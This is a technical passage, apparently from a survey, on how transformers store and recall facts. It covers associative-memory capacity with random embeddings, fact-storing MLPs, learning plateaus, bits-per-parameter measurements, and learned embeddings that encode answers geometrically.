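The formulas for random embeddings are only approximate for real matrices, because they hold in the limit of very large $d$ and capacity approaches that limit slowly. The largest of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is noticeably below $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations unless $N is extremely large, so matrices of ordinary size can store more than the formula predicts. Giorlandino and colleagues measured the threshold for values of $d$ between 24 and 512. It stayed above $1/2$ but fell as $d$ grew, and extrapolating the trend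 gave $0.50 \pm 0.01$.

Barnfield and colleagues propose but have not proved a correction that puts the limit at $d^2 = N(2 \ln N - 3 \ln \ln N)$, apart from smaller terms. They derived it from a simplified model in which the requirements are independent, and it matches their simulations well (the fitted coefficient is $-2.97$, against a predicted $-3$). If the formula were exact, the capacity at $d = 1{,}000$ would rise from 46,500 to about 67,000 facts.

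Relaxing the requirement changes the limit more. Barnfield and colleagues also consider a memory in which the right answer only has to score higher than the average of the top tenth of its competitors, which guarantees it a place in the top tenth of the list. The strongest competitor then no longer sets the limit, and the logarithm disappears. By their formula the capacity is about $0.25\,d^2$, or 246,000 facts for $d = 1{,}000$, if we allow a vanishing share of failures. A top-tenth ranking is too imprecise for a final answer, but it might be good enough in the middle of a network, where later layers can narrow down the candidates.

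### When many subjects share an answer

So far we have assumed that every subject has a different answer, which is true for capitals but not for countries of birth, which thousands of people can share. Suppose $K$ subjects share the answer $y$. In the score of $y$ for an unrelated subject, the $K$ terms from these subjects now contain $u_y^{\top} u_y = 1$ instead of a small random dot product. Each of these terms has a size of $1/\sqrt{d}$ instead of $1/d$, and together they add interference of about $\sqrt{K/d}$, which is as large as the signal when $K$ is about $d$.

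A matrix with $d = 1{,}000$ that stores the birthplaces of several thousand Americans would therefore also return "United States" for many people born elsewhere. Cabannes and colleagues prove that, for the plain sum, the error rate averaged over random embeddings is at least 5% when at least $3(d+1)$ subjects share the most common answer.

Better training can't solve the problem when there are only a few possible answers. With two answers, $a$ and $b$, the choice between them depends only on whether $(u_a - u_b)^{\top} W e_x$ is positive. The matrix $W$ therefore affects the choice only through the vector $W^{\top}(u_a - u_b)$, which has $d$ entries. This makes the task the same as sorting inputs into two classes with a single artificial neuron, and the number of random inputs such a neuron can sort correctly is proportional to $d$. Nichani and colleagues therefore restrict their $d^2$ result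 for linear memories to facts with distinct answers and warn that the capacity may otherwise be as low as $d$.

When there are more facts than the matrix can hold, its error depends on which ones it stores. Cabannes and colleagues studied this for facts with very unequal frequencies, where a fixed share of subjects has the most common answer. Storing every fact with equal weight works worst, because beyond a certain number of facts, interference disrupts recall of common and rare facts alike. Weighting facts by frequency preserves recall of the common ones but loses rare ones even when there is room for them. The best scheme stores roughly the $d$ most frequent facts with equal weight and leaves out the rest. If a fact's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the error of this scheme shrinks in proportion to $1/d$, compared with only $1/d^{1/4}$ for frequency weighting.

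### What each assumption is good for

Orthogonal embeddings are a poor guide to capacity, but they make training much easier to analyse because a gradient step on one fact leaves the scores for all other subjects unchanged. Nichani and colleagues use random embeddings to work out how much a model can store, and orthogonal ones, with $d$ equal to the vocabulary size, to study how it learns.

With random embeddings, each training step on one fact slightly disturbs the others, and training can oscillate. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) analyse only three gradient updates to keep the problem manageable. They find that embedding more tokens in fewer dimensions saves parameters but can make the facts harder to learn.

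Random embeddings model crowding more realistically than orthogonal ones, since the embeddings of 100,000 tokens cannot all be orthogonal in a few thousand dimensions. They also make the lookup table less exact. With $d = 1{,}000$, changing the capital of France from Paris to Tokyo also shifts the scores of both cities for Japan by about 0.03. One such shift is harmless unless the memory is nearly full, but the shifts from thousands of edits can add up.

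The table is still local. The score of "Showing" for "Russ" is no longer exactly zero, but it is random noise unrelated to the chain through Hay.

Real embeddings are not random. Giorlandino and colleagues point out that the threshold stays the same if the embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, because the matrix can undo this stretching. But the theory assumes that overlaps between particular items are accidental, so that "France" is no closer to "Germany" than to "teapot". If training moves related items closer together, the interference between facts is no longer random, and the square-root estimate and the threshold may not hold.

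## Whole transformer layers as fact stores, and how they learn

A $d \times d$ matrix stores fewer than $d^2$ facts, so storing more would require longer embeddings. An MLP with $m$ hidden units can store roughly $md$ facts, ignoring logarithmic factors, so adding hidden units can increase its capacity without lengthening the embeddings.

### Hidden units that sharpen the match

An MLP with four hidden units can map east to north, north to east, and west and south to themselves, which no single matrix can do. Let the rows of the first matrix $W$ be the four directions, and let $\sigma$ set negative values to zero. The input east has a dot product of 1 with its own row, 0 with north and south, and $-1$ with west, so it activates only its own hidden unit. The same is true of the other three inputs. The four hidden vectors are orthogonal, so the second matrix can map each one to any answer.

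This design spends a whole hidden unit, or $2d$ numbers, on each fact. Random hidden units are more economical because many facts share them. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, use units that multiply two random projections of the input:

$$\phi_r(e) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,(a_r^{\top} e)(g_r^{\top} e), \qquad r = 1, \dots, m,$$

where $a_r$ and $g_r$ are random vectors. The second matrix is again a sum of outer products, but with the hidden vector $\phi(e_x)$ in place of $e_x$. A lookup then gives

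$$F(e_x) = \sum_{x'} \bigl(\phi(e_{x'})^{\top} \phi(e_x)\bigr)\, u_{f^*(x')}, \qquad \phi(e_{x'})^{\top}\phi(e_x) \approx (e_{x'}^{\top} e_x)^2 .$$

Squaring leaves the match between a subject and its own key at 1, but shrinks an accidental overlap of 0.03 to 0.001. The approximation has a random error of about $1/\sqrt m$, which is larger than the squared overlaps unless the MLP is very wide. Each of the other facts therefore adds interference of about $1/\sqrt m \times 1/\sqrt d$ to a wrong answer's score, and $N$ of them add about $\sqrt{N/(md)}$. Garcia and colleagues prove that every right answer beats its strongest competitor by at least

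$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{N \ln N}{md}}$$

for some constant $C$. This margin is positive as long as $N \ln N$ is below a fixed multiple of $md$.

Squaring is enough until $m$ reaches about $d^2$. Above that, the squared overlaps are no longer smaller than the random error, and the MLP needs a higher power. Nichani and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for ordinary MLPs, with a power of about $\ln m / \ln d$. When they trained MLPs on random embeddings, the number of facts stored also grew in proportion to $md$, up to a logarithmic factor.

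An MLP stores no more facts per parameter than a matrix, since it has $2md$ parameters. Unlike a matrix, though, it can grow without longer embeddings and can respond to combinations of inputs, as a model must when the subject and relation are separate tokens.

### A recall task with distracting tokens

Nichani and colleagues designed a task that includes this step. Each prompt has a subject token and a relation token at random positions, noise tokens everywhere else, and an end marker. The model must predict the answer for that subject and relation. With $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, there are $NR$ facts. The model is a single transformer layer with $H$ attention heads followed by an MLP, and all tokens have random embeddings.

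They assume that different relations have disjoint sets of answers. This holds for presidents and capitals, but not for birthplaces and places of residence. Let $D$ be the largest number of possible answers for any one relation.

Each attention head attends strongly to its own share of the subject and relation tokens and hardly at all to the noise. Either the attention layer or the MLP can then store the facts.

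**Facts in attention.** Each head's output matrix $W_{OV}$ maps a token to the sum of all answers that could go with it. "France" adds Paris and the French president, while "capital" adds Paris, Tokyo and every other capital. Only Paris receives a contribution from both tokens, so it scores about 2 and the others at most about 1. If different relations didn't have disjoint answers, the correct answer could tie with a wrong one. For example, if Anna was born in Rome and lives in Oslo, while Ben was born in Oslo and lives in Rome, each person and each relation adds both cities, so Rome and Oslo tie on every question.

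If each head works with vectors of $d_h$ numbers, this construction answers every prompt correctly when

$$H d_h \gtrsim N + R \qquad\text{and}\qquad d \gtrsim \max(R, D),$$

where $\gtrsim$ ignores constants and logarithms. The attention layer has $4Hd_h d$ parameters. That is proportional to the number of facts if there are at least as many relations as answers per relation (and at least as many subjects as relations). Otherwise it can be wasteful. For 1,000 people, 10 relations and 1,000 possible answers to each, the product $H d_h d$ has to be about a million to store 10,000 facts.

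**Facts in the MLP.** Here attention only passes on the sum $e_s + e_r$, and the MLP maps this sum to the answer. Suppose the embeddings are orthogonal and each query is rescaled to length one. The query for Anna's birthplace, which is Rome, then has an overlap of $1/2$ with the queries for Anna's residence and Ben's birthplace, which are both Oslo, and no overlap with the query for Ben's residence. A linear store adds the overlaps for each city, so Rome and Oslo tie at 1. Squaring the overlaps first reduces Oslo's score to $1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2$ and leaves Rome's at 1.

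The conditions for this construction are

$$md \gtrsim NR, \qquad H d_h \gtrsim N + R, \qquad m \gtrsim \max_a C(a),$$

where $C(a)$ is the number of facts whose answer is $a$. The embedding dimension $d$ itself only has to grow like a power of a logarithm.

In experiments with trained models of many shapes, the number of facts stored grew in proportion to the total number of parameters. More attention parameters could make up for a smaller MLP, and vice versa. These experiments used as many relations as subjects and only eight answers per relation, which favors storage in attention.

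No method can do much better. Nichani and colleagues prove that a model needs at least

$$NR \log_2 D + (1-c)\, RD \log_2 (M/D)$$

bits to answer every question with certainty, where $M$ is the vocabulary size and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Specifying each fact's answer takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and the remaining term is the cost of recording which answers each relation allows. For 1,000 subjects, 10 relations and 8 answers per relation, the answers take 30,000 bits. The bound is in bits because a parameter count alone can mislead. Some theoretical networks memorise $N$ labels with only about $\sqrt N$ parameters, but each parameter then needs about $\sqrt N$ bits of precision.

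### Building better fact-storing MLPs

Nichani and colleagues' guarantee for MLPs is a factor of $(\ln N)^{11}$ away from this limit. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, removed that factor with a different design. They give each possible answer a short code by projecting its vector onto a few random directions. The code's length need only grow with the logarithm of the number of answers, because random projections preserve the ranking of scores well enough. An MLP then maps each subject exactly to its answer's code, and a final matrix expands the code to $d$ numbers.

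To make the MLP produce one number of the code, they fix one of its matrices at random and solve a system of linear equations for another. This takes about $2N$ parameters for $N$ facts, so the parameter count for the whole code is proportional to $N$ times the code length. The answers' unembeddings have to be reasonably well separated, because unembeddings that are close together need longer codes.

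Trained MLPs still need fewer parameters than the explicit construction to store the same facts. In the experiments of Dugan and colleagues, they needed about 20 times fewer. Garcia and colleagues later reduced the gap to between 6 and 10 times. The theory thus explains how storage grows with size, but not all of the efficiency that gradient descent achieves.

Inside a transformer, an MLP must also handle imperfect inputs, because attention never removes the noise tokens completely. Garcia and colleagues placed fact-storing MLPs behind an attention layer they had already trained. On exact inputs, an MLP recalled every fact as soon as all margins were positive, but the complete model became accurate only when the margins were clearly above zero. Dugan and colleagues likewise found that MLPs storing more facts per parameter were harder for a transformer to use.

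Facts are easy to edit when a model keeps them in a self-contained store. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer model on text about books and authors around a fixed fact-storing MLP, then replaced that MLP with one that stored a revised set of facts. With 10% of the facts changed, the model scored 0.999 on a measure that combines successful edits, unchanged facts and rephrased questions, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method. Ordinary language models don't keep their facts in a separate, replaceable part, so the method isn't ready to use on them.

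### Plausible wrong answers come first

Gradient descent learns these facts in stages. Nichani and colleagues analysed a simplified version of their model, with orthogonal embeddings and no softmax in the attention. They assumed many more subjects than relations, so a relation such as "capital" occurs in far more training examples than any one country does. The weights for relation tokens therefore grow first, and at this stage the model's prediction depends only on the relation. When asked for the capital of France, the model spreads its probability over all capitals, so it usually names the wrong one.

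In one experiment with 4 relations and 8 possible answers for each, the typical probability of the right answer rose from about 1/32 to 1/8, stayed there for a while, and then approached 1. The experiment had only 16 subjects, while the theorem would require at least 128 for these values, so the effect seems to occur in more cases than the proof covers.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found the same pattern in an ordinary eight-layer transformer. They trained it on invented biographies that gave each person's birthplace, university, employer and three other attributes, and tested it on new wordings. The model soon learned how common each attribute value was. Its performance then stopped improving for a period almost proportional to the number of people, before it began to learn facts about individuals.

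The delay came largely from attention. Zucchet and colleagues saved a model at different points in training, then trained a new one from scratch using the saved attention patterns in place of its own. The new model had no plateau when given patterns from after the first model's plateau, but it learned more slowly with patterns from the first thousand steps than with untrained ones. Early in training, the model attends mainly to the words that indicate the type of attribute, and little to the name. The error on an answer therefore produces only a weak update at the name tokens, where the MLPs have to store the fact.

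Mentioning some people more often than others shortened the plateau, because the model could develop the right attention patterns from the few people mentioned frequently. But the rarely mentioned people then took longer to learn. Training on a small group first and then on everyone worked better than any fixed distribution tested.

During the plateau, the model's probabilities match how common each answer is, so its uncertainty is appropriate. Once it starts to learn about individuals, it also gives overconfident wrong answers about people who never appeared in training, though with less confidence on average than for people it was trained on.

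When the model was later trained on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed in the first few hundred steps, while it learned little about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, and an MLP with no attention showed the same behaviour, which suggests that the damage came from interference between stored facts. Mixing in old biographies helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

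### Smaller embeddings need more examples

Vural and colleagues used a task with one relation to calculate how many more examples a model needs when its embeddings are smaller. Each prompt contains $L$ tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of $N$. A marker vector identifies one of these tokens, and the model has to return that token's partner. The model trains on $n$ examples, with one gradient step on the matrix that stores the pairs, then one on the attention matrix, then another on the matrix that stores the pairs.

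Before training, attention is spread evenly over the prompt, so the relevant token contributes only $1/L$ of the store's input. The same dilution affects the attention update, which leaves a useful signal proportional to $1/(NL^2)$. Overlapping embeddings and the limited number of examples add noise. For a model without an MLP, the three steps succeed if

$$d^2 \gtrsim \max\left\{ N,\; \frac{N^{2/3} L^{8/3}}{n^{4/3}} \right\} .$$

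The first term is the capacity limit. Solving the second for $n$ gives $n \gtrsim \sqrt N L^2 / d^{3/2}$. Halving $d$ therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by about 2.8, and doubling the length of the prompts multiplies it by four. The training set also needs at least about $N \ln N$ examples for every token to appear.

With short prompts, a model can have the smallest possible embeddings, with $d$ near $\sqrt N$, without needing more data. It needs more data once the prompt length $L$ exceeds about $N^{5/8}$, which is around 300 tokens for 10,000 facts if we ignore constants and logarithms.

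Experiments agreed fairly well with the formula. When prompt length grew in proportion to $N$ and the number of examples grew like $N \ln N$, the required $d^2$ grew like $N^{2.02}$, compared with a predicted $N^2$. With $N^{1.5}$ examples, the exponent fell to 1.42, close to the predicted 1.33. Adding an MLP allows smaller embeddings, but it increased the total number of parameters in the experiments.

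Longer training reduced the penalty. After 16 passes through the data with a standard optimiser, the scaling was close to the best possible even for long prompts. More data and shorter prompts still helped, but the exact exponents from the start of training no longer applied by the end.

### How many bits trained models store

Researchers compare theory with trained models in bits per parameter. The best single matrix with random embeddings stores about 0.7.

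*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) is the usual reference point for how many facts a transformer can store. Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers on synthetic biographies and found that the models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimated was more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. After 1,000 exposures, models without MLP layers stored nearly as much, which fits the theoretical result that attention can store facts too.

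When seven eighths of the training tokens were worthless, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, such as the name of a reliable website, reduced the drop to a factor of 2. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Later estimates vary. *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris and colleagues, 2026) used random sequences, which contain no patterns a model could learn instead of memorising. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to random labels with a different family of transformers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small trainable matrices added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay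 and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest one-layer model that could memorise a set of random triples perfectly.

| Source | What the model memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures per fact | 1 |
| *How much can language models memorize?* | Random sequences | 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78–0.83 |
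| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random sequences, in an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B | at least 2.00 |
| Basareh and colleagues | 1,560 or more random triples | 2.04–2.19 |

Most of these figures are within a factor of about two of 2 bits, but they don't establish a universal constant, because the experiments differ in data, architecture and length of training, and each measures only what particular training runs achieved. Tuning can matter as much as size. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the attention and MLP parameters needed for $N$ facts grew like $N^{1.5}$. With a fuller search and up to 40,000 exposures per fact, the required embedding dimension grew only like $\ln N$.

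That result seems to contradict the theory, which requires the number of attention and MLP parameters to grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits, and a model with only 4,617 parameters in its attention and MLP layers memorised all of it. If those layers had stored everything, they would have held about 150 bits per parameter, far more than a 32-bit number can hold. But Basareh and colleagues also trained the embeddings, which the theory keeps fixed. The embedding table contained 99% of the model's parameters, and most of the information must have been stored there.

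## Learned embeddings that contain the answers

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes one way an embedding table can store facts. Training writes the answers about a subject into that subject's embedding, and a small MLP selects the one that matches the relation. The embedding of "France", for example, contains "Paris" and the answers for the country's currency, language and president, so it is no longer an arbitrary key.

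Their task has $N$ items that serve both as subjects and as answers. Each of $R$ relations pairs every subject with a different answer at random, which makes $NR$ facts. Unlike in the task of Nichani and colleagues, all relations share one pool of answers, so knowing the relation doesn't narrow down the candidates.

### One block for each relation

The construction begins by giving each of the $N$ answers a code, a list of $6 \log_2 N$ numbers that are each $+1$ or $-1$. For $N = 4{,}096$, a code has 72 numbers, so its dot product with itself is 72. If we draw all 4,096 codes at random, the chance that any two of them have a dot product above 54 is less than 4%. We can therefore pick codes for which, if we score each answer by its code's dot product with the right answer's code, the right answer scores 72 and every wrong one scores at most 54.

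Write $v_a$ for the code of answer $a$, and $g_r(s)$ for the answer to relation $r$ about subject $s$. The embedding of a subject is a stack of $R$ blocks, one for each relation, followed by a zero. The embedding of a relation is all zeros except for its number in the last place:

$$e_s = \begin{pmatrix} v_{g_1(s)} \\ \vdots \\ v_{g_R(s)} \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad e_r = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ \vdots \\ 0 \\ r \end{pmatrix}.$$

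The unembedding of an answer is its own code, padded with zeros. An item such as "Hay" therefore has two different vectors. Its embedding holds the answers to questions about Hay, and its unembedding holds the code that makes "Hay" the answer to questions about someone else.

Attention adds the subject's embedding to the relation's, which gives the full stack of answers with the number $r$ underneath. The MLP then computes a penalty of $2|\ell - r|$ for each block $\ell$. The penalty is zero for the block that the question asks about and at least 2 for all others. Every number $z$ in block $\ell$ becomes

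$$\max(0,\; z - 2|\ell - r|) \;-\; \max(0,\; -z - 2|\ell - r|).$$

With no penalty, this equals $z$. With a penalty of 2 or more, both terms are zero because $z$ is $\pm 1$. Adding up the blocks leaves the code of the right answer.

Suppose Anna was born in Rome and lives in Oslo. Let the code of Rome be $(1, 1)$ and the code of Oslo $(1, -1)$, and let birthplace be relation 1 and residence relation 2. Anna's embedding is then $(1, 1, 1, -1, 0)$. When the model is asked where she lives, attention produces $(1, 1, 1, -1, 2)$. The MLP erases the first block and keeps the second, so the output is $(1, -1)$, which gives Oslo a score of 2 and Rome a score of 0. Ben was born in Oslo and lives in Rome, so his embedding is $(1, -1, 1, 1, 0)$, and the same MLP returns Rome as his residence.

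A single matrix applied to the sum of two embeddings can't answer all four questions about Anna and Ben, even if the embeddings are learned, because the proof holds for any vectors. The selector therefore has to be nonlinear. Its weights depend only on the number of relations and the length of the codes, not on any fact about Anna or Ben. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends the reverse design, in which the MLP itself stores the facts.

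The embedding dimension comes to

$$d = 6R \log_2 N + 1,$$

and the width of the MLP is also proportional to $R \log N$. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, $d$ is 1,153, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 96. These lengths are generous. Distinct vectors of equal length always have a larger dot product with themselves than with each other, so much shorter codes would still rank the right answer first, though by smaller margins.

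Attention can also select the right block. In a version without an MLP, the layer has one head for each relation. The head that matches the question attends to the subject and copies its block, while the other heads attend to the relation token and copy only zeros. Another version uses two heads per layer and discards half of the remaining blocks at each step, so 16 relations take one layer to copy the stack and four to reduce it to one block.

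When every answer belongs to exactly one subject and relation, the unembeddings can store the facts and the stack is unnecessary. The unembedding of "Paris" can be a code for "France" followed by a code for "capital", and attention produces this vector by adding the vectors for the question's two tokens. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, 96 dimensions are enough.

### Counting the parameters

One objection is that the facts have only moved from the MLP to the embeddings. The embedding dimension grows only like $\log N$, but the embedding table has a row for every subject, so its size grows like $NR \log N$, the same rate as the information in the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters is similar to that of a model that stores its facts in the MLP.

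With $N = 4{,}096$, $R = 16$ and $d = 128$, a size at which their trained models recalled everything, there are 65,536 facts. Choosing one of 4,096 answers takes 12 bits, so the facts take 786,432 bits in total. The embedding table has $4{,}096 \times 128 = 524{,}288$ entries, which gives 1.5 bits per entry, or about 1.3 if we account for no two subjects sharing an answer to the same relation. Including the MLP and the unembedding table, which is as large as the embedding table, lowers the figure to around 0.6 bits per parameter. This is well within the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, so learning the embeddings doesn't let a model exceed the limits on storage.

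Storing the answers in learned embeddings reduces the computation per token. To process a token, a model reads one row of the embedding table, which is 128 numbers here, but it multiplies by every weight in an ordinary MLP. An MLP that stored these facts at 2 bits per parameter would have about 390,000 weights, and the model would use all of them for every token.

### Learned against frozen embeddings

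The construction proves that suitable weights exist, which is no guarantee that training finds them. There is a simple reason to expect something similar, though. For a fact with relation $r$ and answer $y$, the gradient for the subject's embedding is

$$\nabla_{e_s} \ell = -\bigl(1 - p(y)\bigr)\, J_r^{\top} (u_y - \varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is again the weighted average of the competing unembeddings, and $J_r$ contains the derivatives of the model's final vector with respect to $e_s$. Each training step on the fact therefore adds the unembedding of the right answer to the subject's embedding, after passing it backwards through the layer. If the layer treats the relations differently, so that $J_r$ depends on $r$, the answers accumulate in different directions. The embedding becomes a sum with one term per relation, or a *superposition* of the answers. Separate blocks are the special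 case where these directions don't overlap. This is only a sketch, because $J_r$ also changes during training.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, using 2 to 16 relations and embedding dimensions $d$ from 32 to 768. The MLP had width $4d$, and attention weighted all tokens equally. In a control, they froze the input embeddings at their random starting values and trained everything else, including the unembeddings.

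With learned embeddings, the models recalled every fact for every number of relations once $d$ reached 128. With frozen embeddings and 16 relations, they needed $d = 512$. The extra trainable parameters in learned embeddings don't explain this difference. The model with frozen embeddings still fell short at $d = 256$, where it had about 1.6 million trainable parameters in its MLP and unembeddings, compared with 1.2 million for the model with learned embeddings that succeeded at $d = 128$.

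A second experiment measured the smallest dimension $d$ at which a model recalled 95% of the facts, using 8 relations and between 128 and 32,768 subjects. With learned embeddings, each doubling of $N$ raised this $d$ by a roughly constant amount. With frozen embeddings, $d$ grew in proportion to $N$ when the MLP's width $m$ was fixed at 64, and as $\sqrt N$ when $m$ was $4d$. Both frozen results are consistent with a capacity proportional to $md$, which grows as $d$ when $m$ is fixed and as $d^2$ when $m$ is proportional to $d$.

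Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to the learned case without testing it against alternatives. Basareh and colleagues found the same logarithmic growth and compared it with other curves on 11 datasets. They could reject a power law and the other forms they tried, but not a logarithm. The curve therefore has support from two separate groups, though only for tiny models and facts without any pattern.

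### Reading, swapping and replacing the answers

A logarithmic curve is compatible with many ways of using the embeddings. To check for a superposition, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted one linear map for each relation, from a subject's embedding to the vector of its answer, and tested it on subjects left out of the fitting. Because the facts are random, a rule learned from some subjects can't help with the others, so the map can only succeed if the answer is in the embedding, in the same form for every subject. It succeeded almost every time in models with enough dimensions. With frozen embeddings it did no better than chance. This was inevitable, because random vectors contain no information about facts drawn independently of them.

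A model might contain information that it doesn't use, so the next experiment tested whether editing a subject's vector changed the model's answers. For a given subject and relation, Ravfogel and colleagues calculated the smallest change to the vector that would turn the readout from one answer into another, such as from Rome to Oslo for Anna's birthplace. They counted how often the model then gave the new answer, and how often its answers for the other relations stayed the same. The geometric mean of these two rates was high in all models with enough dimensions. This score is slightly inflated because they ignored the weaker directions of each linear map and chose the cut-off that worked best for each model.

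In the most telling experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model and replaced all the facts at once, drawing new random answers for every subject and relation. They used the linear maps to calculate, for each subject, the embedding that came closest to giving its new answers, and put these embeddings into the model without further training. An MLP that stored the old facts would answer about one in 4,096 new questions correctly by chance, but the frozen MLP reached substantial accuracy. The same procedure gave near-chance accuracy in models that had trained with frozen embeddings. Some of those models also recalled the new facts well after their embeddings were trained further, so only the result before retraining is evidence for a general-purpose selector.

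This kind of storage would make facts easy to edit. Correcting a fact about Anna means changing part of her row in the embedding table, which leaves everyone else's row unchanged. The swap experiment suggests that the model's other answers about Anna mostly stay the same too.

### What goes wrong when the embeddings are too small

If the dimension is too small for separate directions, the answers about a subject overlap. The selector then returns a mixture of them, and the model should tend to give an answer about the right subject but for the wrong relation. For example, when asked where Anna was born, it would output Oslo, which answers a different question about her. Crowding among the codes should also cause some confusion between similar subjects or similar answers.

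Ravfogel and colleagues classified every error made by models with 16 relations and 24, 32 or 48 dimensions. Between 84% and 89% of the errors were of these predicted kinds. In 78–84% of the errors, the model gave an answer that was true of the same subject under another relation. Random guessing would produce only 0.37% of such errors, because only 15 of the 4,095 wrong answers are true of the subject under another relation. At $d = 48$, the models divided their probability almost evenly between the right answer and the subject's other answers. When they were wrong, the right answer typically ranked third.

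At about 57% accuracy, 39% of the errors made by models with frozen embeddings were of this kind, compared with 84% for models with learned embeddings. But 39% is a hundred times the chance rate, so these errors alone don't show where a model keeps its facts. An associative memory would also produce some of them, because two questions about Anna share a token and therefore have overlapping vectors.

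Ravfogel and colleagues compare these errors to those of large language models, which may confuse one capital with another. That example has the right relation and the wrong subject, the opposite of the usual error in their experiment. It looks more like the plausible wrong answers that Nichani and colleagues found early in training. Choosing the wrong relation is probably unusually common in the experiment because the relations share a pool of answers. In ordinary text, the word "born" rules out "physicist" as an answer, whatever the embedding contains.

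### Lookup tables in large models

Some designers of large models have begun to put more parameters into tables. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, add a module called Engram, which looks up vectors for the last two and three tokens of the text. A fixed formula converts each sequence of tokens into row numbers, and the model fetches those rows from a large table. Because different sequences can land on the same row, and because a phrase can have several meanings, the model also computes a gate between 0 and 1 by comparing the fetched vector $k$ (after a linear map) with the running vector $h$ at that position:

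$$\alpha = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{norm}(h)^{\top} \operatorname{norm}(k)}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

The gate scales the whole contribution from the table up or down, whereas the selector MLP picks out one part of an embedding.

Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each and the same amount of computation per token. The first was a mixture of experts, a design with many MLPs of which only a few run for any given token. The second replaced some of the experts with a table of 5.7 billion parameters. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy rose from 48.8% to 50.7% (TriviaQA) and from 19.2% to 19.4% (PopQA). Accuracy on the reasoning test BBH improved more, from 50.9% to 55.9%. The computer can work out which rows of the table it needs before the model runs, so the table doesn't have to fit in the graphics processor's scarce memory. Keeping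 a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory slowed the system by less than 3%.

Engram's gains in factual recall were small, which suggests that its table mostly stores something other than answers. Cheng and colleagues think the table replaces the phrase recognition that early layers normally do. An ordinary model takes about six layers to assemble "Diana, Princess of Wales" from its tokens. In the model with the table, the vectors at layer 5 resembled those at layer 12 of the model without it. Engram is therefore good evidence that large models benefit from lookups that take little compute, though it is only weak evidence that embeddings contain facts.

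### Longer names, real facts and deeper networks

Names with several tokens are also a problem for the theory. The embedding of "Wales" can't contain the answers to questions about Diana, because the same embedding is used for everything else called Wales. A deep network could build a vector for Diana in its early layers and select the answer from it later. Consistent with this, Ravfogel and colleagues found that simple linear maps recover answers better from the later layers of pretrained models than from their embeddings. But if early MLPs supply the answers in that vector, then MLPs are storing facts after all, and selection explains only the last step of recall.

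Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a one-layer model on about 184,000 sentences that state real facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. The linear maps recovered 71% of the answers from the embeddings of subjects that weren't used to fit the maps, and over 97% in a similar experiment where each name was a single token. Real facts are an easier test than random ones because some answers, such as a person's gender, are easy to guess. Real facts also have regularities that the theory leaves out. In random one-to-one facts, no two subjects have the same answer. But many people are born in Rome, and their embeddings could all have the same component for birthplace, which would make them more alike.

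In the single-hop construction, each embedding still contains only the subject's own answers. The embedding of "Russ" contains the code of "Hay", but nothing about "Showing". It could also hold the answers to two-hop questions, but these would need $R^2$ blocks instead of $R$.

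## Learned embeddings that reflect the whole network of facts

An item's embedding can also reflect facts about other items. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained small models to memorise pairs of linked items. The learned embeddings put two items close together if a chain of links connected them, even when they had never occurred together in training. The researchers call this *geometric memory*. A local store resembles a table that lists each country beside its neighbours, while they compare a geometric store to an atlas.

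A model is said to have memorised a graph geometrically if its score for $y$ given $x$ reflects how close the two items are in the graph, including through paths of several links. In the simplest case, the score is the dot product of the two embeddings, $e_y^{\top} e_x$, with no matrix between them.

Suppose that six items form a ring, each linked to the two beside it. Place them on a circle of radius one, 60 degrees apart. The dot product of two items is then the cosine of the angle between them:

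| Links apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the circle | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Score in a local store | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The training data contain only the links between neighbours. Both kinds of store rank neighbours above items further away. The local store gives every item that isn't a neighbour the same score, while the circle gives different scores to items two links apart and items three links apart. In the circle, however, each item scores highest with itself, so a real network needs an additional mechanism to suppress that answer.

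Noroozizadeh and colleagues also call a store geometric if the arrangement is in a later layer, or if a probe can extract the distances from the embeddings even though the scores don't reflect them. This broader definition lets the idea apply to more networks but makes it harder to refute.

### Finding a path through a graph in the prompt

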